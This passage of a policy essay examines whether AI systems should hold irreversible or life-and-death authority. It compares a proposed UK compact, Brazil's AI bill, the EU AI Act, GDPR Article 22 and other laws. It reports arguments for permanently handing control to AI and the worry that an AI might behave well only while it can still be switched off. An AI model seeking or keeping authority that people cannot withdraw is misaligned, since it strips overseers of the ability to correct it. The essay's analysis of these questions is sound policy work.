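Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but many decisions fall between the two. An AI system that checks one claim for housing benefit is doing a task. If it handles every claim in the country and decides for itself what counts as need, it is governing, although nobody voted to give it that role. A workable test would be who sets the criteria and who can withdraw the system. UNESCO's rule, by contrast, covers a task such as driving if somebody's life depends on it, but not an act of government that is minor and easy to reverse.

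### The call for a Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on one core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

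- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. The day before, the government's AI Security Institute had told him in a letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

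The first guardrail requires only a human on the loop, so agents could take irreversible actions even with the compact in full force. The guardrail would rule out a permanent handover of authority, though, since people who can't take authority back can't step in. The compact is only a proposal so far, and it faces the problem in the institute's letter. Governments can promise to keep control, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it over systems much more capable than today's.

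### The case for handing over authority

The strongest reason for delegating decisions to AI is that people may die if we refuse. Mills describes this as an extension of the argument for self-driving cars. Once statistics show that a machine drives more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive less. If AI could also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, insisting on human decisions would start to look unethical.

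The writer Scott Alexander goes further in a passage quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). He imagines that people have a godlike AI and have satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, meaning that it has the values they wanted. He would rather let it choose its own direction, and suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". He reasons that if it really had good values and understood everything better than people do, their instructions could only make its decisions worse.

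A group can also lose power without its members suffering. European aristocrats lost most of their power as industry grew, and their descendants mostly live longer and more comfortably than the aristocrats did. But that power passed to other people, who could share it with them as voters, whereas after a handover to AI no human's vote would count.

Competition may matter more in practice than any of these arguments. Companies and armies that keep people in charge will lose ground if those run by AI outperform them. Ball, who hopes to avoid this, admitted at Harvard that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window". Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handing control to AI proposed so far, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse or too unstable to last.

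### The case against, and authority that people can take back

Teslo objects partly because most of humanity has never consented to live under an AI government, and can't see what democracy would mean under one. The legitimacy argument here applies to all of humanity, because nobody could vote the government out. Teslo also questions how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent.

The comparison with self-driving cars is weak on that last point. Waymo has a record of hundreds of millions of miles to compare with human drivers, and California could still bar its cars from freeways when something went wrong. There is no such record for AI systems running a civilisation. Good behaviour while people can still switch a system off is limited evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't.

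Nearly every argument for delegating decisions to AI supports doing so now but gives no reason to make the arrangement permanent. If an AI system saves lives, people can keep using it. The only reason to give up the power to withdraw it is distrust of the people who would hold that power later. They might panic over one accident, or a dictator might seize control of the system.

People might foolishly withdraw authority from an AI system that works well, but that risk would have to be large to justify making the authority permanent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system with broad authority eventually goes badly wrong, and a 10% chance that people foolishly withdraw its authority if it stays good. A permanent grant prevents the foolish withdrawal, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%, but leaves people stuck with a bad system 5% of the time. Permanence is then better only if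 a foolish withdrawal would do more than about half as much harm as being stuck with a bad system forever. That is hard to believe, since people who withdraw authority foolishly can usually grant it again.

This supports a middle position, in which people may delegate a great deal of authority as long as they can always revoke it. Anthropic takes roughly this view in its constitution. It expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows, but regards irrevocable grants of high-stakes power as a much bigger step and wants to avoid them for now.

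Authority given to AI can become permanent in practice even if the law allows people to take it back. Suppose a country lets AI run its power grid for twenty years, under a law that lets ministers take back control on a day's notice. By the end of that period, the last engineers who ran the grid by hand have retired, and taking back control would cause blackouts. IMDA warns of a smaller version of this problem, telling companies to preserve their employees' skills so that the business can continue if an agent fails. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science.

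Relying on tax revenue from AI companies could have a similar effect. A government that does so needs its citizens' work less and has less reason to listen to them, while the companies gain influence over the law that is supposed to keep the grant of authority revocable. The process as a whole can become irreversible even if each step could be reversed on its own.

A government that took seriously the need to be able to revoke AI's authority would test that ability, as one tests a backup by restoring it. It could run part of the grid without AI for a week each year, keep enough trained people to do it, and publish what broke. It could also make each grant of authority expire unless the legislature renewed it. Renewal might become automatic, as approvals can when someone handles hundreds a day, but a failed drill would at least give legislators something concrete to debate. The drills would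 cost money and probably reduce safety, because people would run the grid less well than the AI. Whether keeping the option to revoke justifies these drawbacks depends on how much harm a failure could do.

### Would a free choice to hand over satisfy UNESCO's rule?

Suppose every adult in the world could vote, the debate was fair, and a large majority chose to give an AI system permanent authority over life-and-death decisions. That vote would seem to satisfy the literal wording of paragraph 26 of UNESCO's Recommendation, at least on the day it was held, because humans made the irreversible decision to cede authority.

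The problem is that paragraph 26 applies to each irreversible or life-and-death matter, and no person would determine any that arose after the vote. Calling the vote an advance determination doesn't help much, because the voters, unlike the cardiologist who programs a defibrillator, would only have approved a machine that works out its own answers to questions they had never considered.

Paragraph 36 is an even greater obstacle. Authority over everything goes beyond its "limited contexts", and, much like the nurse who had only four seconds and a screen, people who could neither correct the system nor withdraw it would keep ultimate responsibility in name only.

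John Stuart Mill argued that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Voters who permanently handed authority to an AI would go further, because they would also give up the freedom of people not yet born. If they made the transfer revocable, their children could decide for themselves whether to continue it, and might well do so.

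## How national and international rules compare

Few general AI or data laws require a person to make an irreversible decision before it takes effect. Most require someone to supervise the system, or let the people affected ask for a human review afterwards. Brazil nearly made UNESCO's rule binding law, but its senators removed it before voting.

### Brazil's "determinação humana final"

The president of Brazil's Senate set up a commission of jurists in 2022 to draft the country's bill. The commission worked for about a year, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco (2023) then introduced its draft as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. Article 11 required significant human involvement in the decision process and final human determination ("determinação humana final") wherever an AI system's decisions, predictions or recommendations had an irreversible or hard-to-reverse impact, or could put someone's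 life or physical integrity at risk.

Article 11 went further than UNESCO's text. It imposed a legal duty, covered serious injury as well as death, required people to take part before the last step, and had no exceptions. Article 10, which gave people a separate right to ask for a human to review any decision that significantly affected them, did have an exception. An organisation could refuse if it proved that human review was impossible, but it then had to re-examine the decision some other way, consider the person's arguments and repair any harm.

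Read literally, Article 11 would have raised legal doubts about machines that hardly anyone objects to, such as implanted defibrillators. Brazilian courts would have had to decide whether the cardiologist's settings for the device counted as the final human determination.

Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of revising the bill, presented a new draft in June 2024 in which Article 11 only explained where people could go to defend their rights. Gomes also rejected an amendment to a related bill that would have required AI to always be auxiliary to human decisions. He argued that many systems, such as the software that adjusts a digital camera, exist to work without supervision, and that others, such as electrical protection systems, must act faster than a person can react.

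Those are good reasons to reject the amendment, which covered every AI system in every context, but weaker reasons to drop Article 11, since nobody's life depends on a camera's exposure setting. The electrical example is a stronger objection, because a system that cuts the power in milliseconds may well save a life. But an exception for emergency devices would have solved that problem and kept the rule for everything else.

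The protections kept shrinking after June.

| | Bill of 2023 | Draft of June 2024 | Text the Senate passed, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human determination | Required for irreversible or dangerous decisions | Not required | Not required |
| Who can ask for human review | Anyone a decision significantly affects | People affected by high-risk systems, or by systems with relevant legal effects | People affected by high-risk systems |
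| What an organisation can avoid | Human review, if impossible | Human review, if impossible or disproportionately difficult | Human supervision, if impossible or disproportionately difficult |
| What it must do instead | Re-examine the decision, hear the person's arguments and repair harm | Re-examine the decision and hear the person's arguments | Take "effective alternative measures" |

The revised text, issued in the name of the National Congress (2024), still contains traces of the original idea, but in provisions that do not require a person to make the decision. Its general principles include "human supervision and determination", to a degree that depends on the risk. Article 8 requires that supervisors be able to understand a high-risk system, intervene in it and give priority to managing irreversible impacts. Regulators can also consider how reversible the harm is when they add uses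 to the high-risk list.

A smaller change concerns when an official must check a match from a remote biometric system. The 2023 bill required the check "before" anyone took action against the person identified. The Senate's text still requires the check but no longer specifies when, so police could arrest someone first and check the match at the station.

The text also bans autonomous weapon systems, but none of it applies to AI developed and used solely for national defence. The ban would therefore cover a police force or a private security company, but not the army, which is the most likely buyer.

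*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that Gomes removed several protections for workers at the request of the national industry confederation. According to the newspaper Brasil de Fato, the removed protections included a guarantee of human review for automated decisions that affect workers. Zanatta and Rielli, whose organisation had helped with the original draft, still welcomed the result as protective of fundamental rights.

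In *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024), the law firm Covington described the bill as modelled on the EU's AI Act. Gomes's November draft, published by the Senado Federal (Brazil's Senate), described itself as a move away from Europe's precautionary approach, with more regulation after the fact and much less beforehand. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill's structure is European but regulators would decide much of what counts as high-risk later.

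The right to human review depends on a classification that companies may not have to make. Under Article 12, an organisation "may" assess how risky its system is before using it. CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet policy in Brazil, calls this contradictory because the assessment determines which duties apply. It wants "may" changed to "must", with a simpler procedure for small companies.

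The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In April 2025, the Chamber set up a special committee because the bill concerned more than three of its standing committees (Stones Law, *Brazil Senate advances discussions on bill to regulate AI use*, 2025). More than a year later, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still drafting their version and he wanted an understanding with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

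Two weeks later, a Chamber committee approved a separate consumer bill with a right to human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). In late August, during an election campaign, the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still in charge of the main bill, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). Deputies could restore Article 11, but the Senate, which had already dropped it, would then have to agree.

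### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

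This resembles the list of what the hospital nurse needed to make a real decision, but Article 14 gives the nurse the ability to refuse without requiring a decision in each case. A hospital could still comply if it let the pump stop by itself while a trained nurse watched.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is close to final human determination, but requires a second person. The rule doesn't apply to checks that only confirm people are who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage, if legislators consider the two-person requirement disproportionate.

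Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies and how much.

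### Decisions without a human

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers many of these decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies to any software that uses personal data, not just AI.

A person must take part in the decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises its automation, or the person affected has explicitly consented. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards. Under these exceptions, a human often becomes involved only if someone complains.

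In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having a bank employee sign off therefore doesn't take the process outside Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows the score.

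Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply, in modified form, to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

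One advantage of the British change is that a decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature isn't enough. But the act lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, and a minister under pressure to clear a backlog could set that standard very low.

### Treaties and laws elsewhere

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. States that join must ensure adequate oversight of AI, and effective procedural safeguards when a system significantly affects someone's human rights. The explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of such a safeguard. The treaty leaves that choice to each state and excludes national defence.

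South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to have people manage and supervise "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. A separate data protection law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions.

An older Korean law, the general act on public administration, is stricter. It lets an agency fully automate a decision only if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion. Germany's administrative procedure law contains a similar rule. Legislators in both countries assumed that only a person can exercise discretion, so neither rule depends on whether the software is AI or whether the result is reversible.

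China's personal information law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. It doesn't specify what happens after a refusal. In 2021, a government committee issued ethical norms that call for AI to remain under human control at all times, but they are only guidance.

Canada comes closest to UNESCO's rule. A 2019 directive requires federal departments to score each automated system with a questionnaire and place it on one of four levels. The third level describes effects that are often difficult to reverse, and the fourth describes irreversible ones. A human must make the final decision at both levels. But reversibility is only one of many questions, so a system could have irreversible effects and still score too low to face this requirement.

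AI laws in American states mostly protect consumers and workers. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave people an appeal against harmful decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, with human review if technically feasible. A company could skip the appeal if delay might endanger the consumer's life or safety. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, by contrast, treats danger to life as a reason to involve a person. Either approach can be right, depending on whether the danger comes from the decision itself or from waiting for a person to review it.

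California's privacy regulator sets more exact rules. They apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from January 2027.

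In 2025, California's legislature also passed a bill, SB 7, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, and required a human reviewer to look at other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad. Legislators returned to the idea in 2026 with SB 947. Dismissal is a good test of which decisions should count as irreversible, because a worker may have fallen behind on rent by the time an employer reinstates them.

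### The rules side by side

The last three rows come from war, medicine and the work of AI agents. The Brazilian fines are those in the Senate's text, as the law firm Dannemann Siemsen reports them in *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*.

| Rule | Trigger | What the human does | When | Legal force | Main exceptions | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
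| Brazil, 2023 bill | Irreversible effects, or risk to life or physical integrity | Decides | Before | None, as the Senate replaced it | None | Fines proposed |
| Brazil, Senate text | High-risk use | Supervises, and reviews on request | During and after | None until enacted | Defence; impossible or disproportionate supervision | Fines up to R$50 million or 2% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk use | Supervises; two people confirm remote biometric matches | During; before acting on a match | Binding, from December 2027 for listed uses | Defence and national security | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
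| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Takes part, or intervenes on request | Before, or after if an exception applies | Binding | Contract, law, consent | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK, 2025 act | Same as the GDPR | Intervenes on request | Usually after | Binding | Tighter limits for sensitive data | Fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
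| Council of Europe treaty | Significant effect on human rights | Each state chooses | Before or after | Binds states that ratify, once in force | Defence; national security | No fines |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | Supervises | During | Binding | Defence and security | Fines up to 30 million won |
| China, data law | Solely automated decision with major effects | Unclear, once the person refuses | After | Binding | None in the clause itself | Fines up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
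| Canada, directive | High score on a questionnaire | Decides | Before | Binds federal departments | National security systems | Internal measures |
| California, privacy rules | Software replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Hears an appeal, unless people can opt out | Usually after | Binds larger businesses from 2027 | Public bodies | Fines |
| War: US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapon | Approves the type of weapon | Before development and use | Binds the US military | Some supervised defences; urgent need | Internal discipline |
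| Medicine: California's SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care | Decides | Before | Binding on insurers | Approvals; many employer-funded plans | Penalties from the regulator |
| Agents: Singapore's framework | High-stakes or irreversible action | Approves | Before | Soft law | Companies set the checkpoints | None |

Most rules that require a person to decide first are narrow, non-binding or were never enacted. The main exception is California's insurance law, which covers one kind of decision that legislators could describe precisely.

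### An automated deportation order

Suppose an immigration ministry's software checks its visa records and finds that a cook's visa expired 40 days ago and that she has no application pending. The software issues an order to remove her from the country in 72 hours, and no official has looked at her case. In fact she applied for a renewal on time, but a clerk misspelled her surname, so the software didn't match the two files.

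Under Brazil's 2023 bill, the deportation order would be unlawful if a court accepted that deportation is difficult to reverse, because a person would have had to make the decision. That person might have found the other file. Under the Senate's text, she may have no right to a human review, because its high-risk category covers only systems that assess whether people may enter, while the 2023 bill's included all migration management. Regulators could later add removals to the high-risk list.

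Brazil's existing data protection law might help a little. *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide from the industry federation FIEMG, notes that the law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions. But since a 2019 amendment, the law hasn't required a human to carry out the review, so another program could do it using the same incorrect data, such as a misspelled name.

In the European Union, the AI Act might not apply either. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess the risk posed by migrants or help to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, but it doesn't mention removal orders. If the software only compares dates according to rules that officials wrote, it may not even count as AI. A crude program can therefore fall outside a law that would cover a sophisticated one, even though the person is removed from the country in both cases.

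The GDPR covers crude programs, so the ministry would need a law that authorised the automated order and protected her interests. In Germany, it would also have to show that the order involved no discretion or judgement. Britain's data law would generally allow the order unless it relied on sensitive data. She could demand human intervention, but the law doesn't guarantee it within 72 hours.

South Korea has one of the clearest rules against fully automating discretionary decisions. Its immigration law says that officials "may" deport someone, which makes deportation discretionary, so an agency can't automate it completely. In Canada, a questionnaire determines a system's impact level, and a human must make the final decision if the system reaches the third or fourth level.

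In China, the cook could invoke her right to refuse an automated decision. But under the country's exit and entry law, she could challenge a forced removal only by asking the authorities to reconsider, and their answer would be final, so she couldn't take the case to court.

In the United States, no state AI law would help someone facing deportation, because it is a federal matter. Federal law generally requires an immigration judge to decide, though an immigration officer can order a faster removal in some cases. Either way, a person has to issue the order, under rules that Congress wrote long before AI was a concern.

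In this example, old administrative and immigration laws often protect the cook better than new AI laws do, because the old laws regulate the power to deport, whatever software the ministry bought. But they would give her little protection if an official approved the order without opening her file, and none of the rules requires that official to search for similar surnames.

### Why legislators chose supervision and appeal

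One reason the AI Act relies on human supervision, rather than reserving decisions to people, is that it grew out of product safety law. A manufacturer can build a stop button and write instructions, but it can't make decisions for a ministry that later buys the product. The manufacturer and the user can, however, divide the duty of supervision.

Data protection law has a different history but a similar result. It gives individuals rights over information about themselves, such as the right to see a file or correct it. A right to contest an automated decision fits easily into that list, but it has no effect unless the individual uses it.

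FIEMG argues that the right to review should be limited to high-risk systems because reviewing every automated decision would be expensive and complicated. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 250,000 hours, the work of about 150 full-time officials. If people contested only 2% of the decisions, three officials would be enough.

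That argument is much weaker for deportations than for parking fines, where it is strong, because there are far fewer deportations and each mistake does more harm. The saving also depends on people not appealing. If clearer forms led more people to appeal, much of the saving would disappear, so the agency has little reason to improve them.

Legislators also need a trigger that people can apply before a court gets involved. A company can check whether its software is on a list of high-risk uses, but it can't easily tell whether a judge will call an effect "difficult to reverse", and it could face a large fine for guessing wrong. Canada's questionnaire shows that officials can build reversibility into a workable test, though doing so made it only one score among many.

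These reasons show that supervision or appeal is cheaper than a prior human decision, easier to write into law and easier for industry to accept, but not that it protects people as well. For reversible decisions, these advantages may be enough.

### When the appeal comes too late

Luan de Souza Ribeiro, a Brazilian who had lived in French Guiana since childhood, challenged his removal order in a French court in January 2007. The authorities put him on a plane to Brazil less than an hour later, before any judge had considered the case. The court later found the order unlawful. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France had denied him an effective remedy. The case did not involve AI, and he had a right of appeal throughout.

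An appeal can still work if the authorities must wait for the result. The same court had ruled in 2007, in *Gebremedhin v. France*, that an appeal against removal must automatically suspend the removal when the person would face a real risk of torture or similar treatment afterwards. This rule is weaker than final human determination because software could still issue the order, but nobody could carry out a contested order until a person had reviewed it.

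Suppose software issues 500 wrongful deportation orders, 40% of the people affected appeal, and 90% of those appeals succeed. An official who also decides each case first might catch 20% of the errors, like the lenient reviewer described earlier, or 70%, like the strict one.

| | Wrongful deportations prevented |
|---|---|
| Appeal, but removal goes ahead meanwhile | 0, though 180 people later win |
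| Appeal that suspends removal | 180 |
| Lenient official decides first, no suspension | 100 |
| Strict official decides first, no suspension | 350 |
| Lenient official, then an appeal that suspends removal | 244 |
| Strict official, then an appeal that suspends removal | 404 |

A suspensive appeal prevents more wrongful deportations than a careless official who decides first, so a government that had to choose between them should not assume that the human decision protects people better. But the appeal helps only those who use it. The 300 people who don't appeal may not have understood the letter, found a lawyer or known that the order was wrong, and only the official who decides first can protect them.

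Suspending decisions during appeals also has drawbacks. Some people with no case will appeal to gain time, and the state will have to house or monitor them while they wait. In deportation cases, this is usually a small harm compared with sending someone to the wrong country. The harm is greater when delay endangers someone, as it would if every appeal over a donated liver stopped the transplant.

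Suspending a decision until an appeal is heard also doesn't help when nobody can appeal in time. A person targeted by a drone gets no notice, and a patient in a coma can't contest a prognosis. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the customer may not find out until the records can no longer be restored.
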